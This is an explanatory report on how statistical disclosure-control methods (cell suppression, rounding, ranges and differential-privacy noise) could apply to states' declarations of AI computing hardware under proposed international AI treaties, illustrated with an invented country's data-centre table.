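# Statistical noise and disclosure control in national compute reports

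## What a compute report would declare and what a state would want to hide

Disclosure control, which US agencies call "disclosure avoidance", is the set of methods that statistical offices use to publish figures about a population without revealing facts about any one person or firm in it. An office can publish less detail by rounding, grouping or giving ranges (coarsening), leave a figure out of a table (suppression), or change the data or the published figures by random amounts (noise infusion).

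States may come to need disclosure control for reports on their AI hardware. Researchers have drafted several international agreements that would limit the development of AI, largely by controlling the computing power ("compute") it runs on. A state that joined one would have to declare its stock of AI hardware, either as a national total or as a table broken down by region or type of owner. A Verifier, meaning an international body or a rival state, would use the declaration to judge whether the state was keeping to the agreement. Few governments would willingly disclose everything they know about their own data centres, some of which may serve their armed forces and intelligence agencies. Rounding, ranges, withheld cells or random noise might protect sensitive facts while keeping the declaration useful to the Verifier. Whether they can do both depends heavily on which fact the state wants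 to hide and from whom.

### Computing power as a treaty quantity

AI development needs data, algorithms and hardware, and hardware is the easiest of these to count. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' Scientific Advisory Board, argues that compute suits verification partly because frontier AI cannot do without it, as the amount used in training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. The brief adds that the hardware sits in large clusters and data centres, which outsiders can monitor more easily than data or algorithms.

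"Compute" can mean either the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), or the speed at which hardware can do arithmetic, measured in FLOP per second. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposed schemes in *How to Catch a GPU* and note that a treaty could set its threshold in either unit, or in "total processing performance", which multiplies speed by the number of bits in each operation. A national compute report describes hardware, so speed is the natural choice.

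Chips differ too much in speed for a bare count to work, so totals are usually given in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used AI chip from Nvidia. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines the unit as 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, or a total processing performance of 15,824 (989 times 16). A chip twice as fast counts as two. The conversion ignores some things that matter in training, such as memory, and Scher and colleagues accept this because they consider speed more important. A treaty would have to fix the conversion for every type of chip before any noise was added, or two honest officials could report different totals from the same inventory.

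The more chips a country has, the less time it needs for a training run of a given size. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running at 8-bit precision and half their peak speed, would need 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations, where monitoring of training runs begins under their draft, and two years to perform 10²⁴, where a ban begins. At the same speed per chip, a country with a million H100-equivalents would reach the banned level in about 17 minutes if all the chips could work on one run without loss. Some loss would make the run slightly longer, but the difference between two years and a few minutes explains why a rival would care about the size of the national stock.

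### What the published proposals ask for

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, of which seven include a registry of chip locations and five include reports on how the chips are used. They write that most existing capacity would come under control through declarations that states make when they join the agreement.

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, wrote their unusually specific proposal as a full treaty text. The treaty would cover any cluster of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of H100s at 2025 prices. Within 120 days, each party would send a register of these clusters to an international inspectorate, the Coalition Technical Body. The register would list the chips' location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers, as well as the connections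 between them. Parties would have to update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

This register is an inventory, and the methods of statistical offices are of little use for one because there is no useful way to round a serial number. If a treaty demands such a register, disclosure control can only be applied afterwards, when someone compiles figures from it for readers who are not entitled to see the original.

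Under the draft, those readers could include the United States, China and the public. Its article on gathering and sharing information requires the inspectorate to take precautions to protect commercial, industrial, security and state secrets. It also requires the inspectorate to give the United States and China everything it receives or generates, including the registers, and states that the inspectorate "does not filter or withhold information" from either. A later article, mostly about testing AI models, allows the head of the inspectorate to share detailed information with the parties or the public if this may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. Scher and colleagues acknowledge some tension between publishing and keeping secrets, but reply that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, publishes detailed reports despite having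 its own confidentiality rule.

An appendix sketches stages by which states might reach such a treaty, and the reporting in the early stages looks more like statistics. At first the United States and China would make "limited declarations" of what they know about chips and hardware. Later they would exchange confidential annual disclosures about their most consequential AI systems, including the locations and capacities of data centres, while other countries would volunteer the number of their data centres above an agreed size. An official could round or blur a count of data centres or a capacity figure for a region.

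The treaty text limits the size of training runs, puts large clusters under monitoring and allows for limits on yearly chip production. Neither the text nor the appendix caps a country's total compute, but such a cap is useful to consider because the declared total would then be the test of compliance.

The wider literature on verifying AI agreements pays close attention to secrecy, but mostly of a different kind. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) define "declared" uses of compute as self-reported ones, preferably reported through technology that preserves confidentiality. They mainly want to keep models, data and code confidential. One of their methods compares a data centre's reported compute use with the total it should have used, which requires a figure for the hardware. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*,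 Cankaya drafts a system for rival states that would preserve privacy and fit onto existing equipment.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a low-tech and a high-tech way to verify where chips are. In the first, states report their chips and inspectors count them. In the second, a chip's location is established by how quickly it answers servers around the world, which might reveal only the general area. This amounts to coarsening, although it results from the limits of the measurement rather than a deliberate choice.

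### Three secrets and three audiences

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describe a transparency-security tradeoff, in which the openness that would prove compliance may also make a state less secure. They assume, pessimistically, that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that future treaties may have to cover even that work. Verification would then have to be compatible with secrecy. Secrecy about compute can concern any of at least three facts, and a method that hides one may not hide the others.

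A state may want to hide that a site exists because others could attack it. In their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues list easier monitoring, and disabling if necessary, as an advantage of concentrating chips. As a last resort, the treaty permits sabotage and military strikes on the hardware of a state that is developing superintelligence. A list of sites would also provide targets in other conflicts. A declaration can reveal a site without naming it, for instance through a count of sites or a nonzero figure for a region thought to have none.

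The existence of a large commercial data centre may be public, but the amount of hardware inside is sensitive. A company might not want competitors to know how fast it is expanding, and a defence ministry might not want anyone to infer the scale of a programme from the size of its computer hall.

The national total is strategically sensitive because it indicates how quickly a state could train a powerful model if it abandoned the agreement, and how much AI-driven work it could sustain in a crisis. A state might want to hide that it is well below the limit and therefore behind, or that it is close to the limit and has little room left. The total can also reveal the size of an individual site, since a reader who knows the total and the size of every other site can find it by subtraction.

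What a state would want to hide depends as much on who will see a fact as on the fact itself. An inspectorate has the strongest claim to exact figures, and a treaty can bind its staff to secrecy. IAEA staff, for example, face criminal penalties for leaks. A treaty has to specify whether inspectors would see the exact numbers behind a noisy report. Rival governments have the most use for a secret and no such duty to keep it. Anything released to the public reaches their analysts as well as companies, journalists and researchers. A published figure therefore has to be safe even if its best-informed reader sees it, and that reader may already have satellite images and chip sales records to compare it with.

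Under the START I treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged coordinates and site diagrams for their strategic arms through a classified agreement that kept them from the public. Scher and colleagues cite this as a precedent for their register, and their draft treaty would give the two leading powers similar access to each other's information. The United States and China would see all of each other's sites, with sizes and totals. Noise in a published summary could hide those facts from third countries and the public, but not from the two rivals. Disclosure control would matter between rivals only under a different treaty, in which the inspectorate kept the registers to itself or no register existed and the rivals had to judge each other by declared totals.

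### An invented country

Suppose a treaty of that other kind limits each state to one million H100-equivalents, and consider an imaginary country that has exactly that much. Its compute is spread across eight sites, each run by a different operator. The North has three commercial sites, with 400,000, 120,000 and 40,000 H100-equivalents, and one government site with 25,000. The South has two commercial sites, with 250,000 and 60,000, and two government sites, with 90,000 and 15,000. The country's declaration groups the sites by region and type of owner.

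| Invented country, thousands of H100-equivalents | Commercial | Government | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 560 | 25 | 585 |
| South | 310 | 105 | 415 |
| Total | 870 | 130 | 1,000 |

All three secrets are in this table. The North has a single government site, so the figure of 25 reveals both that the site exists and how large it is. The figure of 560 for commercial sites in the North combines three operators, but one of them accounts for 71 per cent of it, and a reader who used 560 as an estimate for that operator's site would know that the site could be no larger. The total of 1,000 shows that the invented country complies with the limit but could not add any compute without exceeding it.

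### Hiding contributors and hiding totals

Statistical offices developed disclosure control so that they could publish totals while keeping individual contributions secret. A census office, for example, wants to publish a region's population without revealing the details of any one household. It can do both because each household is such a small part of the total. Random error large enough to obscure one person's contribution barely changes a national population count.

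The invented country has only eight contributors, and the largest holds 40 per cent of the total. To leave a reader unsure whether that site exists, the office would need random errors roughly as large as the site itself, so a true total of 1,000 might easily be published as 600 or 1,400. The government site in the North is much easier to protect, since errors of around 25 would largely hide it and shift the total by only a few per cent. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much a published result can help anyone tell apart two similar sets of true data. It requires the designer to name a protected difference, D, the size of change in the true figures that the noise has to hide. D would be 25 for the small government site and 400 for the largest commercial site.

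Mathematically, D does not have to be the size of a contributor. A state that cares about its total could ask for enough noise to hide any change of 200 in that total, whichever sites it came from. But the Verifier wants to know the same total. Noise that prevents a rival from telling 1,000 from 1,200 also prevents the Verifier from telling a country at the limit from one that has exceeded it by 200. A census office rarely faces this conflict, because the people who use its tables seldom want the information it hides.

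The conflict is worse the closer a state's true total is to the limit. A country with a true total of 500 could blur its report by 100 or so in either direction and still leave little doubt that it was below 1,000. The invented country is a harder case because its total is at the limit, so any uncertainty that protects it could also hide a violation. Hiding a small site is a more modest aim and closer to the methods' original purpose. If a state wants to hide 25 and a Verifier wants to catch an excess of 200, there may be an amount of noise that suits both.

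### Precedents in arms control

Arms control specialists have faced the problem of secret declarations before and have mostly turned to cryptography. A state hands over a cryptographic fingerprint of each entry in its declaration, called a commitment, which fixes the entry without revealing it. If the state later discloses an entry, the other side can recompute the fingerprint to check that nobody has altered it. *Managing Sensitive Information for Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (Glaser, 2021) shows what such a "privacy-preserving declaration" of warheads might look like. In its example, the state has disclosed the entries for one site, so a reader can see the site, the warhead type and a time stamp, while the other entries remain strings of meaningless characters. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) traces earlier proposals to use commitments and blockchain-based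 escrows for phased transparency in treaty declarations.

Unlike noise, commitments leave every entry that the state opens exact, and the state protects information by choosing which entries to open and when. But anyone can count the entries, so a list with one line for each warhead reveals the number of warheads unless the state pads it with blanks. A similar list of chips would reveal the number of chips. Without padding, the cryptographic declaration is like the census table in that it hides the particulars but reveals the total.

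Some work on nuclear inspections is closer to the statistical approach. *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018) proposes measuring privacy by how much an inspector learns from a procedure, given what the inspector already knew and which design details the state most needs to protect. It also requires the procedure to accept real warheads and reject fakes. A noisy compute report would have to meet similar requirements, since it must clear states that comply and expose those that do not. The paper, however, covers the physical inspection of warheads, not the publication of figures.

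The closest precedent for differential privacy itself comes from Idaho National Laboratory, a US government nuclear research centre. *Revealing Statistical Trends while Maintaining Differential Privacy* (Wilsdon, Reyes and colleagues, 2022) applies the technique to data about a reprocessing facility, a plant that recovers usable material from spent nuclear fuel. The work responded to a request from the IAEA, which receives many declarations every day and wanted better ways to analyse them. The setting is international verification, but the aim is to reveal trends in one plant's data. A ceiling on a national total raises the harder problem that the invented country illustrates. A handful of searches of preprints and the web found no published proposal to apply differential privacy to a state's declaration of compute, but one may exist.

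## Rounding, ranges and withheld figures

To protect respondents, statistical offices withheld figures, rounded them or replaced them with ranges for decades before differential privacy was invented, and many still do. These methods don't require calibrated noise. Two existing schemes, one for chemical plants and one for data centres, already apply some of them to declarations much like a compute report.

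The invented country's table can show what each method would hide. Its figures below are in thousands of H100-equivalents, so 25 means 25,000.

### Deciding which figures are unsafe

A statistical office needs a test to identify figures that reveal too much to publish. For tables that count people, the usual test is a minimum number of respondents, often three or five. For tables of quantities, such as sales or computing power, the test must also consider the size of each contribution, because one contributor among dozens may supply nearly all of a total. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Report on Statistical Disclosure Limitation Methodology* (2005) describes the tests that US agencies use. The Committee has since replaced the report with a newer toolkit, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics' practice is still based largely on the report, according to the Bureau's *Quarterly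 Census of Employment and Wages Questions and Answers*.

One of the tests that the Committee favours is the p-percent rule, which starts from the best-placed reader, the second-largest contributor to a total. That contributor can subtract its own figure, which leaves the largest contributor's figure plus those of all the smaller ones. The rule assumes that it can guess the sum of the smaller ones only to within 100 per cent, so somewhere between zero and twice the true value. Its estimate of the largest contributor could then be wrong by as much as the smaller ones' sum. The cell is unsafe if that sum is less than p per cent of the largest contributor:

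total − largest − second largest < (p ÷ 100) × largest

If p is 15, the cell for commercial sites in the North fails. Its total of 560 is made up of three sites with 400, 120 and 40. Subtracting the two largest leaves 40, which is less than 15 per cent of 400, or 60. The operator of the 120 site could work out that the other two sites have 440 between them, guess that the smaller has at most 80, and place the largest between 360 and 440, which is within 10 per cent of the true figure. The national total passes, since subtracting 400 and 250 from 1,000 leaves 350, well above the same threshold of 60.

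A cell with only one or two contributors fails whatever the value of p, because nothing remains after the subtraction. The other three cells inside the table therefore fail, because the North has one government site and the South has two sites of each type. The regional totals and the totals by type of owner all pass, though the government total passes narrowly (15 against 13.5).

An older test, the dominance or (n, k) rule, treats a cell as unsafe if its n largest contributors make up at least k per cent of it. In 2005 the US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service used a version with n = 1 and k = 60. Commercial sites in the North would fail this too, since the largest has 71 per cent of the total. But a cell with contributions of 50, 49 and 1 would pass, even though the second contributor could work out that the largest contributed between 49 and 51. The Federal Committee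 on Statistical Methodology prefers the p-percent rule partly because it protects more consistently.

Both tests depend on how little the reader already knows. The pq rule, a variant of the p-percent rule, lets the office replace the 100 per cent with a smaller figure, q, for readers who can make better guesses. For the invented country's national total, the break-even q is about 17. A reader who knew the size of the 250 site and could estimate the other six small sites to within 17 per cent could use the exact total to estimate the largest site's size to within 15 per cent. A statistical office may be able to assume that its readers know less than that, but a state whose rivals have satellites and chip sales records should not assume this.

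Agencies may publish their rule but are supposed to keep p secret. The Committee gives the example of an agency that uses a p of 20 and hides a total of 100, withholding just enough other cells to keep readers from estimating that total to within 20 per cent. A reader who knows p and calculates that the total lies between 80 and 120 can infer that it is exactly 100. This secrecy would be hard to maintain in a treaty, because the parties would probably have to negotiate p, and the rivals from whom the rule is meant to protect the figures would then know it.

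### Withholding cells

Withholding a cell because it fails a test is called primary suppression. Suppose the office in the invented country withholds only the cell for the government site in the North. A reader can subtract the 560 for commercial sites from the regional total of 585 and recover the missing 25. To prevent this differencing attack, the office also has to withhold other cells that may be harmless in themselves, which is called complementary suppression.

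Withholding the 560 as well would not be enough, because a reader could still get 25 by subtracting the South's 105 from the government total of 130. Any row or column with a blank needs at least two blanks, so in a table this small all four inner cells must be withheld. The Bureau of Labor Statistics faces the same problem with metropolitan areas made up of several counties. When it withholds one county's figure, it also has to withhold another county's figure or the one for the whole area.

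With all four cells blank, the table still shows the totals. If the hidden figure for government sites in the North is x, then the figure is 585 − x for commercial sites in the North, 130 − x for government sites in the South, and 285 + x for commercial sites in the South. None of these can be negative, so x must lie between 0 and 130, and a reader cannot narrow the range further from the table.

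This is a simple case of a linear-programming attack. The attacker treats the table as a set of equations and uses standard software to find the smallest and largest values each blank could hold. If the two values are equal, the attacker has the exact figure, and if they are close, the attacker has a good estimate. Offices run the same calculation on their own tables before they publish. In large tables, two blanks in every affected row and column may still not be enough to protect the withheld figures, and the same figure may appear in several linked tables. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology notes that software for choosing the extra blanks handles sensitive cells one at a time and so tends to withhold more than necessary.

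A range of 0 to 130 seems ample protection for a site of 25, but the North's commercial sites are less well protected, because their true figure of 560 must lie between 455 and 585. The four withheld figures also depend on a single unknown, so anyone who learns one can work out the rest. The two commercial operators in the South can add their figures to get 310, then work out that the government site in the North has 25. A rival with good evidence that the South's government sites have at least 90 could narrow the range for the North's government site to between 0 and 40.

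A second publication can also reveal withheld figures. *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW* (Webb, Protivash and colleagues, 2025) describes this risk in the US Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages (QCEW). The Bureau of Labor Statistics and 53 states and territories each own part of the data and can publish it separately. One state's tables, combined with the Bureau's, could expose another state's protected figures. A government that withheld regional compute figures would likewise have to consider whether company accounts and electricity statistics could reveal them.

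Suppression does little to hide a site's existence. In recent QCEW files, the Bureau still publishes the number of workplaces in a cell when it withholds employment and wages. If the invented country did the same, its table would show one government site in the North, with its size withheld. Leaving out the count would help only a little, because a zero is useless as a complementary suppression, and a reader who knows how offices choose which cells to blank would suspect that a blank cell isn't zero.

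Suppression also does not protect the national total, which is still reported exactly. If the state withheld the total too, the Verifier would have nothing to compare with the limit.

The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology also describes controlled tabular adjustment as an alternative to leaving cells blank. The office replaces each sensitive figure with one far enough away to be safe, then adjusts the other figures until the table adds up. The invented country could declare 85 for government sites and 500 for commercial sites in the North, and 45 and 370 respectively in the South, and every total would still be exact. But an inspector who found 25 at the North's government sites, where the state had declared 85, would have trouble telling the adjustment from a lie.

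### What suppression costs

Suppression removes much of the detail in the QCEW, which covers more than 10 million workplaces and about 95 per cent of US civilian wage and salary jobs. According to Webb and colleagues, the Bureau withholds about 60 per cent of the QCEW's roughly 3.6 million statistics. The Bureau gives the same percentage for the most detailed level, which breaks down each county by industry.

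Withholding removes much less data when categories are broad. According to the Indiana Business Research Center's *Filling in the holes*, the Bureau withheld 12 per cent of county figures for manufacturing employment in 2016 under the broadest industry codes, but 89 per cent under the finest. A compute report would probably be closer to the second figure, because a few large sites can dominate any cell. The invented country would have to withhold every cell in its table except the totals.

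Some users estimate the missing figures, as the Indiana centre does for its own research. Webb and colleagues point out that suppression is designed to stop only a weak attacker, who can use linear algebra but has no outside data. The QCEW withholds more than half of its detail, yet a well-informed reader might still work out the missing figures. An agency could instead publish ranges in place of the blanks, an approach that Cohen and Li compare with suppression in *A Comparison on Data Utility*.

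### Rounding

Mather notes in *What Does "Coarsening" Look Like?* that US agencies have generally combined rounding and other coarsening with further methods. But in June 2026 the Department of Commerce made coarsening the preferred method for its census and economic statistics. Unlike suppression, rounding can obscure the national total and hide a small site altogether.

Suppose the invented country rounds every figure to the nearest 200. The table below compares the rounded figures with what a reader could deduce after suppression, and with a refinement called controlled rounding.

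| Invented country, thousands of H100-equivalents | Exact figure | Reader's bounds after suppression | Rounded to nearest 200 | Controlled rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North, commercial | 560 | 455 to 585 | 600 | 600 |
| North, government | 25 | 0 to 130 | 0 | 0 |
| South, commercial | 310 | 285 to 415 | 400 | 200 |
| South, government | 105 | 0 to 130 | 200 | 200 |
| North, total | 585 | exact | 600 | 600 |
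| South, total | 415 | exact | 400 | 400 |
| Commercial, total | 870 | exact | 800 | 800 |
| Government, total | 130 | exact | 200 | 200 |
| National total | 1,000 | exact | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Conventional rounding reduces the figure for the government site in the North to zero, which could mean any value below 100 or no site at all. The true national total could be anything from 900 to just under 1,100, so the published total could hide a breach of the limit.

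A reader can still learn more than the rounding was meant to allow, because the rounded figures do not add up. Taken alone, the 600 for commercial sites in the North means between 500 and 700. But the 400 for the South means at least 300, and the commercial total of 800 means less than 900, so the North must be below 600. Comparing the three published figures halves the range for the North.

How much conventional rounding protects a figure also depends on where the boundaries fall. Totals of 901 and 1,099 would both round to 1,000, but 899 would round to a different figure from 901. If a rival already believed the national total lay between 950 and 1,050, it would learn nothing from a declaration of 1,000. If it believed the total lay between 850 and 950, it could use the same declaration to rule out the lower half of that range. A state cannot know which of these beliefs its rival holds.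 Any later change in the rounded figure would also reveal that the true total had crossed a boundary.

Random rounding makes the boundaries less sharp. The office randomly rounds each figure up or down to a neighbouring multiple of 200, usually with odds that make the result correct on average. The 25 in the North would become 0 seven times in eight and 200 otherwise. The 560 would become 600 four times in five and 400 otherwise. The method is partly coarsening and partly noise infusion, since it uses chance to produce a coarser figure.

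After random rounding, a published 1,000 could come from any true total above 800 and below 1,200, twice the range that conventional rounding allows. With these odds, however, a figure that is already a multiple of 200 never changes, so the invented country's total would always be published as 1,000 and a true zero would always stay zero. The North's government figure of 25 would have a one-in-eight chance of being rounded up to 200, and readers would then know for certain that the North had government compute.

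If an office randomly rounds each cell separately, the table may again fail to add up. Controlled rounding avoids this by choosing among the neighbouring multiples so that every row and column adds up to its total. In the invented country, it can differ from conventional rounding in a single cell, giving 200 instead of 400 for commercial sites in the South. This removes the mismatch that gave the reader extra information, but makes the error in that cell larger. The Committee reports that a solution always exists for a two-dimensional table, but that US agencies seldom used the method.

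### Ranges under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Ranges resemble rounding, except that they can vary in width, with narrow ranges for small figures and wide ones for large. States have used them in treaty declarations since the 1990s. Under Part VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, each member state must declare any site that produces more than 30 tonnes a year of a "Schedule 3" chemical, which has uses in weapons but which industry also makes in large quantities. For each such chemical, the state reports the site's production in one of five ranges, which are 30 to 200 tonnes, 200 to 1,000, 1,000 to 10,000, 10,000 to 100,000, and above 100,000.

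Along with these ranges, each state declares much more exact information, namely the name, owner and address of every site and the national quantity of each chemical it produced, imported and exported. Other member states can ask the Convention's secretariat for a list of sites, with their owners, addresses and chemicals. The list leaves out the production ranges, so a rival government can learn where a plant is and what it makes, but not even roughly how much. This suits a chemical company with commercial secrets, but it would not help a defence ministry that wanted to hide the existence of a data centre.

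The 200-tonne boundary is also the threshold for routine inspection, so the range gives the inspectorate roughly what it needs to decide whether a site is liable to inspection. Inspectors can visit a site to check that its activities match the declaration. Part VIII sets no ceiling on a country's output of Schedule 3 chemicals, so nobody has to use the ranges to judge whether a country has produced too much.

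If the invented country declared the size of each site in ranges of 10 to 50, 50 to 200 and 200 to 1,000, it would have three sites in the lowest range, three in the middle and two in the highest. Readers who added up the boundaries could place the national total only between 580 and 2,750. If the country also declared its exact total of 1,000, as the Convention's model would require, readers could work out that neither large site exceeds 620, because the six smaller sites have at least 180 between them and the other large site has at least 200. This would cut the width of the top range almost in half.

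A treaty that limits total compute could set a range boundary exactly at the limit. The invented country could then declare "500 to 1,000", which would clearly claim compliance without revealing how close it was to the limit, since a state with 501 would declare the same range. But a range this wide offers little to compare with outside evidence, so the verifier would have to believe the claim or check it by other means.

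### The EU's data-centre reports

The European Union already collects confidential information about the size of data centres and publishes summaries of it. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) applies to centres whose computing equipment needs at least 500 kilowatts. Every year their operators report power demand, energy and water use, floor area, server capacity and other details to a European database. The European Commission can see all the entries, national governments can see those for their own territory, and both must keep information on individual centres confidential.

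The public gets totals for each country and for the EU as a whole, including the number of reporting centres, their installed power and their energy use. It also gets the number of centres in each of five size categories, the highest of which is anything above 10 megawatts. That category would be too broad to reveal much about AI hardware. The smallest site in the invented country has 15,000 H100-equivalents, and would exceed 10 megawatts if these were actual H100s running at their full 700 watts. All eight sites would then fall in the top category, and readers would learn from the categories only that eight sites exceeded 10 megawatts.

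The regulation also allows a country's average efficiency figures for one type or size of centre to be published only if the category has at least three centres. A category like the invented country's commercial sites in the North would pass, although it fails the p-percent rule, because a minimum number doesn't account for one site's dominance. The regulation sets no such minimum for national totals. If a country had only one reporting centre, its total power demand would be that centre's, although the Commission might withhold the figure because of the duty of confidentiality.

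The EU exempts military sites from reporting instead of applying disclosure control to their figures. Data centres that serve only a member state's defence and civil protection do not have to report to the EU database, according to InfoCom's *Η Κομισιόν ενέκρινε κανονισμό για ετικέτες βιωσιμότητας στα κέντρα δεδομένων* (2026), a Greek news report. An energy-efficiency scheme can work without these sites, but a limit on a country's total compute would mean little if it left out the armed forces.

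Schmidt and Joyner (2026), in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law*, report that Microsoft and the lobby group DigitalEurope proposed the confidentiality clause in early 2024 and that the Commission adopted it almost word for word. Ten legal scholars told them the clause could breach EU transparency rules, particularly those on access to environmental information. The Commission replied that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal. People close to the matter said the Commission feared operators would stop reporting if their figures became public.

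Reporting has remained incomplete despite the confidentiality clause. Schmidt and Joyner write that by April 2026 only 36 per cent of eligible centres, about 770, had reported, and that the Commission considered only 80 per cent of the data reliable. Even fewer operators might have reported without the clause, so these figures do not prove that publication would be harmless. But a national total based on such reports could be far too low even before rounding.

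In September 2026 the Commission proposed public labels that would reveal a little more about individual centres by grading their use of energy and water. The energy grade would depend on a centre's total energy consumption divided by that of its computing equipment. The National Law Review's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings* (2026) reports that a ratio of 1.15 or less would earn an A, and anything above 1.9 a G. The European Parliament and the Council had two months to object. The grades coarsen the ratio and also leave out size, since a small centre and a huge one can have the same ratio. InfoCom reports that each centre's total electricity use would remain unpublished.

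## Adding calibrated noise to a single report

Differential privacy adds random noise that protects the chosen fact even against a reader who knows everything else in the data, whereas the protection from suppression and the p-percent rule depends on how little readers already know. The office can also announce how much noise it uses, so rival states could negotiate the settings openly, which they could not do with a secret p.

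Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced the idea in 2006. According to *Slowly Scaling Per-Record Differential Privacy* (Finley, Caruso and colleagues, 2025), the US Census Bureau has since adopted it for some 2020 census products, and the US tax authority has adopted it for data on college graduates.

### Choosing which data must look alike

The designer first decides which pairs of datasets, called "neighbours", a reader should struggle to tell apart. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) treats two datasets as neighbours if they differ in one record, with one person's data replacing another's. *Privately Answering Queries on Skewed Data via Per Record Differential Privacy* (Seeman, Sexton and colleagues, 2023) treats them as neighbours if one has a single extra record, which hides whether somebody contributed at all.

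In a compute report, a record could be a chip or a whole site. Adding only enough noise to hide one chip would be pointless, because the office could then publish a site's size almost exactly. Hiding a whole site may take so much noise that the total becomes useless. Webb and colleagues describe the same dilemma for business data. Noise that hides one employee barely protects an employer, but hiding all of Disneyland Resort, which has about 36,000 employees, would take so much noise that the region's statistics would be meaningless.

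Once the designer has chosen the neighbours, the definition is short. Let M be the procedure that turns data into a published result, including its random noise. M satisfies ε-differential privacy (ε is the Greek letter epsilon) if, for every pair of neighbours S and S′ and every set of possible results E,

Pr[M(S) is in E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(S′) is in E]

The data are fixed, so the only randomness comes from the noise. The inequality also holds with S and S′ swapped, so it limits the ratio of the probabilities in both directions. If ε is 0, the two datasets produce every result with equal probability and the report is worthless. If ε is 0.1, the probabilities differ by at most about 11 per cent, and if ε is 1, they differ by a factor of at most 2.72.

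The same factor limits how far a report can shift a reader's odds. Suppose a reader knows every other site in a country and thinks one more site is as likely to exist as not. After a report with ε = 1, the reader can be at most 73 per cent sure either way. With ε = 4 the limit is 98 per cent, which gives little protection.

### Hiding whether a site exists

The amount of noise depends on the "sensitivity" of the published figure, which is the most it can change between neighbours. When neighbours differ by one site, the sensitivity of a national total is the size of the largest site that could exist. If the treaty's parties publicly agree that no site will count for more than 400,000 H100-equivalents, the protected difference, D, is 400,000.

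The standard way to satisfy the definition is the Laplace mechanism. The office draws an error from a distribution that peaks at zero and falls away exponentially on both sides, with density

e^(−|z| ÷ b) ÷ 2b

for an error of z, and it sets the scale b to D ÷ ε. Adding or removing a site moves the whole curve sideways by at most D. At any given point, the height of the curve then changes by a factor of at most e^(D ÷ b), which is e^ε, as the definition requires.

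With D = 400,000 and ε = 1, the noise scale b is 400,000. The standard deviation of Laplace noise is √2 times its scale, or about 566,000 here. Half of all such reports would be wrong by more than 277,000, and because the invented country's true total is 1,000,000, about one in 24 would be below zero. Raising ε to 4 would cut the standard deviation to 141,000, but a reader who started with even odds on whether the site existed could then be 98 per cent sure.

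The cap must be public and fixed in advance. Suppose the office instead based the noise on the largest site in its own data. Then b would be 400,000 with the 400,000 site included and 250,000, the size of the next largest, without it. Anyone who learned the scale would learn the exact size of the country's largest site. Keeping the scale secret would not restore the guarantee, because very large errors are far more likely at the larger scale. For results far enough from the true total, the ratio between the two probabilities exceeds any limit, so no value of ε satisfies the inequality. Finley and colleagues set the noise in their own experiments from the medians of confidential data, and acknowledge that an agency could not do this under ordinary differential privacy.

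The cap is also hard to choose. As Seeman and colleagues explain, a cap that is too high adds unnecessary noise, while one that is too low biases the total because the office counts each larger record as if it were at the cap. With a cap of 100,000, the standard deviation in the invented country would fall to 141,000, but the office would count only 530,000 of its 1,000,000 H100-equivalents. A state could exploit such a cap by concentrating its chips in a few very large sites. The treaty could prevent this by forbidding sites above the cap, but that would limit construction and be much harder to negotiate than a statistical setting.

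### Hiding only how large a site is

A state may accept that everyone knows where its big data centres are and want to hide only how much hardware each contains. Two datasets are then neighbours if they list the same sites and differ only in the size of one site, by at most D, which is set here to 25,000.

For this case it is convenient to use Gaussian noise, which follows the familiar bell curve. Dong and colleagues measure its protection with a different parameter, μ (mu), and for noise with a standard deviation of σ (sigma),

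μ = D ÷ σ

Telling two neighbours apart is then at least as hard as deciding, from one random draw, whether a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 is centred on 0 or μ. If μ is 1 and a reader thinks two values 25,000 apart are equally likely, they will guess the right one at most 69 per cent of the time.

With D = 25,000 and μ = 1, σ is 25,000. About 95 per cent of reports would be within 49,000 of the invented country's true total, a tolerable error for many purposes.

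This noise also helps hide whether a site exists, but the protection weakens quickly as the site's size increases. Doubling the difference a reader is looking for doubles μ. The next table applies this to each site, assuming the reader knows all the others exactly and starts with even odds that the site exists.

| Invented country, site size in thousands of H100-equivalents | μ for the site's existence (σ = 25) | Best chance of guessing correctly whether it exists |
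|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.6 | 62% |
| 25 | 1.0 | 69% |
| 40 | 1.6 | 79% |
| 60 | 2.4 | 88% |
| 90 | 3.6 | 96% |
| 120 | 4.8 | 99% |
| 250 | 10 | almost 100% |
| 400 | 16 | almost 100% |

The noise hides the two smallest sites, both run by the government, reasonably well. It does not hide the larger ones as well, although a reader still could not determine their size precisely. Sites that change together are also more exposed. If the government expanded each of its three sites by 25,000, the total would rise by 75,000 and μ for the whole expansion would be 3.

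Gaussian noise does not satisfy ε-differential privacy for any finite ε, as *A Statistical Viewpoint on Differential Privacy* (2024) points out. A large enough error can make the wrong dataset look more likely than the true one by any factor. In the example, an upward error of 3.5 standard deviations would make a total 25,000 too high look 20 times as likely as the true one, but upward errors at least that large occur only about once in 4,300 reports.

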